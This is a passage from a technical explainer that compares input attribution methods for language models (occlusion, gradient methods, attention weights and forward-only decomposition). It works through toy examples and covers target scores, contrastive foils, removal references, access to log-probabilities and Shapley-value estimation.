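# Choosing an input attribution method: occlusion, gradients, attention and forward-only decomposition compared

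## What input attribution is, and why four methods can give four answers

Input attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to that output. In a language model, the parts are usually tokens (words and word fragments), but they can also be sentences or whole passages. The output being explained has to be one number, called the target score, such as the score the model gave to a particular next word. For example, if a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a researcher can ask how much of the score for "Paris" depended on "France" and how much on "capital".

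Input attribution is commonly used for debugging. If a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", a high score on "cabinets" suggests that the model matched the verb to the wrong noun. *Week 7* of Bau Lab's interpretability course notes gives this example. It also warns that a high score does not prove that the output needed the token, and recommends changing the input to check.

The word "attribution" has other meanings in the field. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers two other kinds alongside input attribution. Component attribution scores internal parts of the model, such as single neurons or layers, and training data attribution scores the examples the model learned from. Some researchers also use the word for finding a source that supports what a model wrote, which *Unifying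 Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls corroborative attribution.

### From tokens to logits

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a series of additions, which is convenient for attribution. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds two outputs, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block.

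Attention is the step that moves information between positions in the text. An attention block contains several heads. To update a position, a head computes an attention weight for that position and for each earlier one. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head also multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a learned matrix, which gives a value vector. It then scales each value vector by its weight, adds them up and passes the total through an output matrix. In symbols, the head adds to position i the quantity

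Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ W

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on position j, vⱼ is the value vector at j and W is the output matrix. The size of a token's contribution therefore depends on the weight and on the value vector together.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a logit (an unscaled score) for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

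A forward pass runs the model from input to output. A backward pass carries derivatives from the target score back to the embeddings to find how steeply the score rises or falls as each number in them changes.

If a transformer consisted only of additions and multiplications by fixed matrices, its logits would split cleanly into one contribution per token. They don't because the attention weights depend on the tokens, the feed-forward function is nonlinear, and normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector. Much of the difference between attribution methods comes from how they handle these three steps.

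### Four families of methods

Occlusion removes or replaces part of the input, runs the model again and records the change in the target score. It needs no access to the model's internals, but scoring each token separately takes an extra forward pass per token.

Gradient methods compute attribution scores with a backward pass. The simplest, input×gradient, multiplies each embedding by its gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, which represents the part being absent, to the actual input. Relevance propagation changes the rules of the backward pass so that it divides the model's output score among the inputs layer by layer.

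Attention methods use the attention weights as scores. A model has many heads in many layers, so these methods also need a rule for combining the weights.

Forward-only decomposition splits each internal vector into parts contributed by each input, using values from the forward pass and no derivatives. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) does this with frozen attention, treating the attention weights from the original run as constants. It keeps only the important edges of the graph that links token representations across layers.

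### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of these methods can produce a text with the high-scoring tokens coloured in, and the result is easy to believe. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Readers tend to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will believe it.

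Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs. The highlights would still have no connection to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, and that the same is true of comparing explanations with answers supplied by people. A heat map with "France" in bright red has therefore not yet passed any test of faithfulness.

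They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies both the distinction and this graded view to a newer kind of interpretability method.

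### A three-token example

Consider one attention head that reads three tokens, A, B and C. To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be a single number instead of a vector. The attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the values are 0, 2 and 2. The weighted contributions are then:

- A: 0.6 × 0 = 0
- B: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6
- C: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

They sum to 0.8. Suppose the output is this sum, capped at 0.5. The cap is a crude stand-in for the nonlinear steps of a real model. The target score is the output, 0.5.

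| Method | A | B | C | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Where did the head look? |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | What would a tiny change in this value do to the output? |
| Occlusion (value set to zero) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | How much would the output fall without this value? |
| Forward-only decomposition | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | What share of the sum came from this token? |

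Attention ranks A first, although A added nothing to the sum. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) describes this case, where a large weight is applied to a vector of almost no length. It also reports that in BERT, an early transformer, the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage received large attention weights but contributed little, because their transformed vectors were small.

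The gradient is zero for all three tokens because the sum is 0.8, so a small change to any value leaves the sum above the cap and the output unchanged. Input×gradient multiplies the gradient by the values, so it also gives zero. These zeros correctly describe how the model behaves very close to this input, but they don't imply that no token mattered.

This is usually called saturation, and it can happen without a hard cap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so a gradient score makes the input look almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients also count the slopes along the path from the baseline to the input, and would give 0, 0.375 and 0.125 in the three-token example.

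Occlusion gives only B a nonzero score. Setting B's value to zero lowers the sum to 0.2, so the output falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and B scores 0.3. Setting C's value to zero lowers the sum to 0.6, which is still above the cap, so the output stays at 0.5 and C scores zero. (Deleting the token from the text would be a different operation, because the head would then recompute its weights.) C's score means that removing C doesn't change the output while B is present. Once B is gone, removing C lowers the output from 0.2 to 0. Removing both therefore lowers the output by 0.5, although their separate scores add up to only 0.3.

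Saturation can also make every token look unimportant under occlusion. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output stops changing once its two inputs sum to 1. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient is zero and removing either input alone has no effect, so occluding one input at a time gives each a score of zero, although the output depends on both.

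Forward-only decomposition attributes 0.6 of the 0.8 to B and 0.2 to C, or 75% and 25%. Ferrando and Voita's measure, which scores each part by its closeness to the total, gives the same shares here. These shares describe how the head formed the sum, but they don't account for the cap, so they don't show whether the output would have stayed the same without C.

### Why the answers differ

All four rows of the table are arithmetically correct, and removing the cap helps show why they differ. Without it, the output is 0.8, and occlusion and input×gradient both give 0, 0.6 and 0.2, the same amounts that decomposition found in the sum. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that occlusion, input×gradient, integrated gradients and two forms of relevance propagation all give the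 same scores on a linear model. On a nonlinear model, none of these methods can give scores that add up to the effect of removal for every possible group of inputs. In this example, one score per token cannot show that B and C can partly substitute for each other.

Even without the cap, the plain gradient would disagree with the other scores. It would equal the attention weights, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because a small increase in A's value would raise the sum faster than the same increase in B's or C's. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with two investments. After ten years, each dollar in the first returns 1.05 dollars, and each dollar in the second returns 10. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare these rates, which favour the second. But if the investor originally put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first ranks higher by contribution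 to the final capital, with 105,000 dollars against 10,000.

The two kinds of score have different units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks for geoscience, points out that a gradient is measured in output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in output. Plotting both on the same colour scale hides this difference.

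Such disagreement is common outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only when the methods share the same choices, including the reference and the way of representing an absent input. Otherwise it reflects those choices. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reach a similar view from simulations in which they knew how each input affected the outcome. One input had an average value of 2 and added its own value to the outcome, so its average contribution was 2 against a reference of zero but 0 against its own mean. The simulations used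 small networks and tabular data, so they show that the effect exists but not how much of the disagreement on large language models it explains.

Attribution scores can still mislead. A method may compute its intended quantity inaccurately, for instance when it approximates an average from too few points, or a researcher may use its scores to answer a question they don't address. A's weight of 0.6 is an exact measure of how much the head attended to A, but it is unfaithful as an account of what the output relied on.

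The choice of method therefore depends on the question, and "Which tokens mattered?" is too vague to settle it. Occlusion directly measures the effect of removal, so it suits a researcher who wants to know whether an answer would stay the same without a retrieved document. Decomposition is a more natural starting point for questions about composition, such as which tokens supplied the content of a vector in the middle of the network.

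## Fixing the output score, the input units and the reference

Before running any method, a researcher has to decide which number to explain, which pieces of text will receive scores, and what it means for a piece to be absent. Each decision can change the ranking of the inputs even if the method stays the same. The researcher's access to the model limits these choices.

### Probability, log-probability or logit

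Write z(t) for the logit of token t. Softmax gives the token the probability

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability is z(t) − log Σₖ exp(z(k)). Ferrando and colleagues list logits and probabilities as the common targets for gradient methods.

Probability is the easiest target to read, but it compresses evidence near 0 and 1. If only the target t and one rival f have a realistic chance, the gradient of p(t) is p(t) × (1 − p(t)) times the gradient of the logit difference z(t) − z(f). That factor is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, about 0.01 when it is 0.99 and about 0.001 when it is 0.999. A confident model therefore produces tiny probability gradients even when the input strongly affects the logit difference. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes an extreme case in which an image classifier assigned the label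 "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The heat map computed from the probability failed to highlight the animal, while the one computed from the logit highlighted it.

Log-probability drops the factor p(t) but keeps 1 − p(t), so it also flattens as the model becomes certain of t. Within one prompt, probability and log-probability rank single tokens in the same order under both input×gradient and occlusion. Their results differ when a researcher adds or averages scores, because probability gives most weight to cases where the model was undecided. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

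The logit avoids this compression, but its zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by adding the same term to every logit of an image classifier. The term depends on one corner of the classifier's last pooling layer. The probabilities stay the same, but the logit-based heat maps become badly distorted. For this kind of reason, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) restricts integrated gradients to probabilities.

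A single logit also misses evidence that works by lowering the logits of competing tokens. If a word lowers the logit of "are" by 3 and leaves the logit of "is" unchanged, "is" becomes more likely, but the word scores zero for "is". *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) accounts for this in multiple-choice questions by measuring the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the mean change across all four options.

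The difference between the target's logit and the rival's, z(t) − z(f), solves both problems. A constant added to every logit cancels, and a fall in the rival's logit raises the score as much as an equal rise in the target's. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the same number, because the log of the softmax sum over the vocabulary cancels too.

Most of the evidence on this choice comes from activation patching, which overwrites a model's internal vectors with vectors from another run and measures the change in the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, while it recalled facts about a named subject. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise, the ratio of effects at the subject's last token to those at its middle tokens was 1.74 with probability as the target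 and 0.77 with the logit difference, so changing only the target changed which position had the larger effect.

Probability can also hide opposing evidence because it cannot fall below zero. In another of their experiments, the altered prompt had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03. Their detection threshold was a fall of about 0.027, so an attention head that suppressed the name would be detected only if it pushed the probability almost to zero. One such head lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it with this measure but detected it with the logit difference.

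Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several targets, since each takes little compute compared with a forward pass, and they trust the logit difference most when the results disagree. But the logit difference also changes when an intervention damages the model and flattens all its predictions, so a project should record both logits as well as their difference. Probability remains useful for comparing models, because their logits often have different scales (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024).

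### Contrastive targets and foils

A logit difference needs a foil, a token the model could have produced instead. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced this approach for language models with the example prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary input×gradient usually gives the highest score to the word just before the predicted one, which here is "from". That word explains the "-ing" ending, but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". The important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

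Let q(t | x) be the model's output for target t given input x, and q(f | x) its output for the foil. Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i, and x₋ᵢ the input with that embedding set to zero. Yin and Neubig define a contrastive gradient

g*(xᵢ) = ∇ₓᵢ [q(t | x) − q(f | x)]

and use it in two of their three scores:

- Contrastive gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g*(xᵢ)
- Contrastive input×gradient: g*(xᵢ) · xᵢ
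- Contrastive erasure: [q(t | x) − q(t | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x₋ᵢ)]

For input×gradient and erasure, a researcher can score the target and the foil separately, then subtract the foil's score from the target's. For the gradient norm, the researcher has to subtract the gradients before taking absolute values.

Consider "The key to the cabinets", with "is" as the target and "are" as the foil. The logits below are invented for illustration.

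| Removed word | Logit of "is" | Logit of "are" | Score for "is" alone | Score for "are" alone | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 7.0 | | | |
| key | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| to | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| cabinets | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

"Cabinets" is the most important word when the score is the logit of "is" alone. It raises that logit because a verb is likely after a noun, but it raises the logit of "are" even more. Its contrastive score is therefore negative, which means it is the word pushing the model toward the wrong verb. The score for "key" rises from 1.5 to 2.0 because "key" also lowers the logit of "are". The score for "to" drops to zero because "to" raises both logits equally. If the model had written "are", the researcher could explain the error by swapping target and foil, which would reverse every sign.

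Yin and Neubig tested the approach on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. For each pair, they marked the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, such as the subject of a verb, and checked whether each method ranked it highly. Contrastive scores did better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random scores. The gain tended to be larger when the marked word was further from the prediction. However, agreement with a grammatical rule shows only that the scores are plausible.

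They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had ranked higher. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Contrastive scoring raised their accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% for input×gradient and from 63.1% to 64.6% for erasure. The gains are small, so the main reason to use a foil is to make the question precise.

The choice of foil therefore needs a justification. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by the evidence that separated them from a target. For the target "black", other colours fell into one group and words such as "Asian" and "Italian" into another. Some tasks have a natural foil. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models worked examples, most of which fitted two rules, such as "add two letters" and "double the letters". Their foil was the answer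 that the wrong rule would give. In open-ended text, the model's second choice is a reasonable default, unless it is only a spelling variant of the first. If two answers begin with the same token, the comparison has to start at the first token that differs. A later section covers the further problems with scoring a whole answer.

### From tokens to words, passages and examples

Tokens are often too small a unit for the question. A rare word may span several of them, and a user of a search system wants to know which document mattered. Some methods give a separate score to each entry of a token's embedding. Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways to combine these scores into one per token. A norm keeps only their size, while a dot product with the embedding also keeps the sign, which is needed to separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

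The next step, from tokens to larger units, can reverse a ranking. Take three passages of three tokens each:

| Passage | Token scores | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 | 0.2 | **1.8** | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | **1.2** | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.0** |

Each rule ranks a different passage first. The signed sum estimates a passage's net effect, so A's strong positive and negative scores cancel out. The sum of absolute values measures a passage's total effect in both directions, but it tends to favour long passages, where many small scores add up. The maximum picks out a single decisive token, such as a date, but misses evidence spread across a sentence. The signed sum is the natural choice for the question "Which document supported this answer?"

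Occlusion can avoid the problem by removing the whole unit. Ye and colleagues summed token scores within each worked example for their gradient methods, but for erasure they removed the whole example. The two procedures can disagree when tokens substitute for each other, as B and C partly did in the three-token example.

Even a whole example can be too small a unit. In Ye and colleagues' task, the one example that ruled out the wrong rule was informative only when compared with another example. They therefore counted a method as successful if it ranked that example in its top two, and also reported a stricter measure that required it to rank first.

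Researchers also have to decide which tokens to score. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) removed tokens only from the supporting passage or the film review. Otherwise, the words just before the answer could get high scores because removing them leaves a broken sentence.

### What "absent" means

Most attribution scores compare the input with a reference, a version in which some part is missing. The researcher can remove a token by deleting it, setting its embedding to zero, blocking attention to it or replacing it with other text. Input×gradient also has an implicit reference, because its score is a linear estimate of the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero. Later sections compare removal techniques and the references used in integrated gradients.

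The reference determines which property of the text the score measures. Deleting "cabinets" removes the plural, the mention of furniture and the noun that completes the phrase. Replacing it with "cabinet" changes only the number, so it better tests whether the plural misled the model. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, and using an Italian translation instead traces the language.

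A close replacement also hides the effect of whatever the two versions share. Replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" shows what depends on the particular person, but it can't show that the model needed a political leader's name, because both names are.

Different references can produce different findings on the same model. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the embeddings against replacing a token with a similar one. With noise, the effect of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that did not occur in training, and they recommend replacement where a suitable token exists, but they do not conclude that the results with noise are false.

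It also helps to compute the target score on the reference. If a model gives the same answer with equal confidence without the document, it may be relying on what it learned in training, and the document has little effect on the score to divide among its sentences.

### What the model's owner lets a researcher see

| Access | What a project can measure | Available methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | How often the answer changes across repeated runs | Occlusion, best with large units |
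| Output log-probabilities | The answer's log-probability, and its gap from any foil in the returned list | Occlusion |
| Full weights | Any target score, gradients, attention weights and internal vectors | All four families |

Detecting small effects from text alone takes many samples. If an answer appears about half the time and the researcher samples each version of the prompt 100 times, the difference between the two frequencies has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Log-probabilities remove most of this noise. They also give the exact logit difference if the service returns the foil among its top alternatives.

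In late 2026, many leading closed models return only text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop log-probability requests unless they turn reasoning off. They can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two can't supply log-probabilities. A project should still test the feature first, because users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, obtained log-probabilities from several GPT-5 models with reasoning off but got server errors on some requests for two or more alternatives.

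Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible API ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty, according to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature (the setting for randomness in sampling) below 1, so researchers can't lower it to make the answers more repeatable.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A year and several models later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why they had disappeared (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), and was told that Gemini 3.x models intentionally no longer return them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user described requests that had worked until that day and then failed. A long project should therefore save its raw outputs as it goes.

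Gradients, attention weights and decomposition all require a model with downloadable weights. A researcher can study such a model instead of a closed one, but the scores then apply only to the open model.

### A specification to write down first

Because so many of these choices can reverse a ranking, a project should fix them before anyone sees a heat map. For the example above, the entries might be:

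| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the plural "cabinets" pull the model toward "are"? |
| Model and access | One named version of an open-weight model, with full weights |
| Inputs | 200 sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun |
| Target score | Logit of "is" minus logit of "are" at the next token, with both logits saved |
| Units | Whole words, using the signed sum if a word has several tokens |
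| Eligible words | Every word in the sentence, but no special tokens |
| Reference | The same noun in the other number, such as "cabinet" for "cabinets" |
| Result that would count against the hypothesis | Making the noun singular raises the target score by less than 0.5 on average |

The threshold in the last row depends on the project. If the researcher changes an entry after seeing the scores, the write-up should report the results under both versions.

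## Occlusion: removing parts of the input and measuring the change

The simplest form of occlusion, leave-one-out, removes one part of the input at a time and measures the change in the target score. If s(x) is the target score on the full input and x₋ᵢ is the input without part i, then part i scores

Δᵢ = s(x) − s(x₋ᵢ)

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, apply this formula to answers that a model writes from supplied documents. Their target score is the log-probability of the whole answer, and the procedure is:

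1. Run the model on the full prompt, and save the answer and its log-probability.
2. Remove one part, such as a sentence, and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
3. Give the model the shortened prompt followed by the saved answer, and read off the log-probability of that answer. The model doesn't write a new one.
4. Subtract this number from the original log-probability.
5. Put the part back and move on to the next.

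A prompt with d parts takes d + 1 forward passes. Suppose the answer has a log-probability of −2 with the full prompt and −5 without a certain sentence. The sentence scores 3, so the answer is about 20 (e³) times less likely without it. A negative score means the answer is more likely without the sentence.

### Ways to remove a token

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts removal methods by how they remove a part of the input, which model behaviour they explain, and how they turn the results into scores. A companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), fits 26 existing methods into this scheme. Researchers often use the software's default way of removing a part, although every option changes something besides the token's content.

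| Removal | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Later tokens move forward, and the sentence may stop being grammatical |
| Mask or padding token | The model reads a filler that it may never have met in ordinary text |
| Zero embedding | The position remains, with a vector that belongs to no word, and other positions can still attend to it |
| Blocked attention | The remaining attention weights grow so that they sum to 1 again |
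| Plausible replacement | The new token brings a meaning of its own |

Deletion works best on whole sentences, because the remaining text usually still reads normally, but it can change what that text means. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage about John, then Charlie, then what "he" sometimes does. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

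Mask tokens suit models such as BERT, which were trained to fill in masked words, but most generative models were trained without them. A researcher who uses padding tokens should check whether the software also blocks attention to them. If it does, the choice of filler hardly matters, because the method is effectively blocking attention to the removed tokens.

In the three-token example from the first section, the measured effect of B depends on how the researcher removes it. The attention weights on A, B and C were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the values were 0, 2 and 2, and the output was the weighted sum, capped at 0.5. Setting B's value to zero lowered the output by 0.3. If the researcher blocks attention to B instead, the weights on A and C rise to 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 and 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.143, so that they sum to 1. The weighted sum becomes 0.143 × 2 = 0.286, and the output falls by 0.5 − 0.286 = 0.214.

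Without the cap, the two removals disagree more:

| Token | Value set to zero, with cap | Attention blocked, with cap | Value set to zero, no cap | Attention blocked, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.214 | 0.6 | 0.514 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.133 |

Token A adds nothing to the sum, so zeroing its value has no effect. But A takes up 60% of the attention, so blocking it moves that share to B and C and raises the sum from 0.8 to 2.0. Both results are correct, because zeroing the value shows what A's content added, while blocking shows what the head's output would be if it could not attend to A.

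In a full model, the researcher also has to decide where to block attention to B. If they block it only from the last position, information about B can still reach that position through other tokens that attended to B in earlier layers.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An altered prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may reveal little about how the model handles normal text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) illustrates this with a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative, whose predictions are explained by replacing the word with a mask token. Training on the labelled words doesn't determine the classifier's output for a mask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives "terrible" a 0.95 probability of being negative. "Terrible" then scores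 0.05 if the classifier gives the mask 0.90, but 0.65 if it gives the mask 0.30.

Training the model on masked text would make such inputs familiar, but, as the paper notes, the researcher would then be explaining a different model. An easier safeguard is to remove some words that have no bearing on the answer, as a control, and record how far the target score moves. If deleting an irrelevant word shifts the score by 0.8, a shift of 1.0 from deleting a relevant one is weak evidence that the model relies on that word.

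Plausible replacements attack the problem directly. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, take theirs from RoBERTa, a second model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Each round replaces a random 30% of the tokens and measures the fall in the target token's probability, Δp. Every replaced token's running score then rises by

log((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp))

and every other token's score falls by the same amount. If the probability drops by 0.5, the change is log 3, or about 1.1, in each direction. Over many rounds, a token builds up a high score if the probability tends to drop whenever it is among the replaced ones. A softmax turns the running scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The rounds end once the model still ranks the target among its top three predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

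ReAGent needs only output probabilities from the model under study. Each round requires at least one call to that model and one to RoBERTa, and the stopping rule makes the number of rounds unpredictable. The scores start from random values, so researchers should repeat the procedure with several random seeds. The softmax makes every score positive, so a token that lowers the target's probability gets a small positive score, much as an irrelevant token does.

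A single replacement can be a lucky or unlucky draw. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over all of them instead. For a response r and a prompt x, they define the score of token i as

Aᵢ = log [ p(r | x) / Σₜ b(t) p(r | x with t in position i) ]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and b(t) is the probability of token t in that position given the rest of the prompt. Bayes' rule gives b(t) from the model's own next-token probabilities, so the method needs no second model and has no settings to tune. However, it needs one run per vocabulary entry for every prompt token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries, so a 30-token prompt would take about 1.5 million runs. In tests on six small models and seven prompts, the scores usually matched or beat those of ordinary occlusion, LIME (described below) and ReAGent, but seven prompts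 are too few to rank the methods.

Replacement methods make a token look unimportant if the surrounding text makes it easy to guess, because the replacements will mostly be the same token or a synonym. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones with few likely alternatives. Their method therefore measures what a token adds beyond the rest of the prompt.

Value zeroing leaves the input alone. When a researcher changes a token's vector, the model also computes new query and key vectors, which set the attention weights, so the heads read from different places. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) avoids this by setting only the token's value vectors to zero, in one layer at a time, and keeping the attention weights as they were. If yᵢ is the layer's normal output at position i, and yᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is its output with token j's values at zero, the score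 is the cosine distance

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(yᵢ⁽ʲ⁾, yᵢ)

Value zeroing requires full access to the weights. Covering every token and layer takes roughly as much computation as one extra forward pass per token. The paper tested the method on BERT and two related models, using sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. Value zeroing gave more credit to that determining word than the attention-based scores did.

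However, Cᵢⱼ measures a change in an internal vector, and a large change there may not change the answer. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024), a later application, rescales the scores to sum to 1. This makes tokens easy to compare within a layer, but it hides how much the context changed the vector overall.

### Redundant and jointly needed evidence

Removing one part at a time can mislead, even with a perfect way of removing text. For example, suppose the input has two sentences and the target score is 1 if the model gives a certain answer and 0 otherwise. Without both sentences, the model never gives that answer.

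| Case | Score of first sentence | Score of second sentence | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

When either sentence is enough, leave-one-out makes both look irrelevant. When the model needs both, each gets full credit and the scores add up to twice the real effect. The last column detects these cases by comparing the joint removal with the separate ones:

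I₁₂ = Δ₁₂ − Δ₁ − Δ₂

where Δ₁₂ is the effect of removing both. A positive value means that the sentences can stand in for each other, and a negative one that they work together. For B and C in the three-token example, with values set to zero, I = 0.5 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.2, so they are partial substitutes. Checking every pair takes d(d − 1)/2 extra runs and still misses a fact that appears three times.

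How often this matters depends on the text. Liu and colleagues compared the effect of removing a whole paragraph with the sum of its sentences' separate scores, using Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The two correlated at 0.97, so interactions within paragraphs were mostly small. The test doesn't cover repetition across paragraphs, which is common in search results and can affect their shortcut of scoring paragraphs first and then examining sentences only in the highest-scoring ones. If two paragraphs state the same fact, both can score near zero, and the shortcut then skips their sentences.

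### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with interactions by testing each part alongside many different subsets of the others. Let v(S) be the target score when only the parts in S remain. With d parts in total, part i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. An equivalent description is easier to picture. The parts enter an empty prompt one by one in random order, and φᵢ is the average change in the target score at the moment when part i enters.

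In the three-token example with values set to zero, adding B raises the output from 0 to 0.5 if it comes before C, and from 0.2 to 0.5 if it comes after, so B's score is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.4. C adds 0.2 if it comes before B and nothing otherwise, so it scores 0.1 and no longer looks irrelevant. A scores zero. The scores sum to 0.5, the full output.

This corrects the totals but loses some information. In the two-sentence table, each sentence gets a Shapley value of 0.5 in both cases, so the values don't show whether the sentences repeat the same evidence or work in combination. The researcher still needs the joint removal to determine which.

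Shapley values also depend on how the researcher removes a part. If the researcher blocks attention to a part instead of zeroing its value, and sets the output to zero when the head has nothing left to attend to, the scores for A, B and C become −0.036, 0.321 and 0.214. C's share of the output rises from 20% to 43%, although the model and the formula are the same.

### Regression on random removals

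An exact Shapley calculation needs 2ᵈ runs, so researchers usually sample. One approach is to remove random subsets of the parts and fit a linear model that predicts the target score from which parts remain. Each coefficient then serves as a part's score. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' account, LIME, KernelSHAP and their own method, ContextCite, all work this way. With vₖᵢ equal to 1 if part i remains in run k and 0 if not, and yₖ for the target score of that run, they choose the coefficients wᵢ and the constant b that minimise

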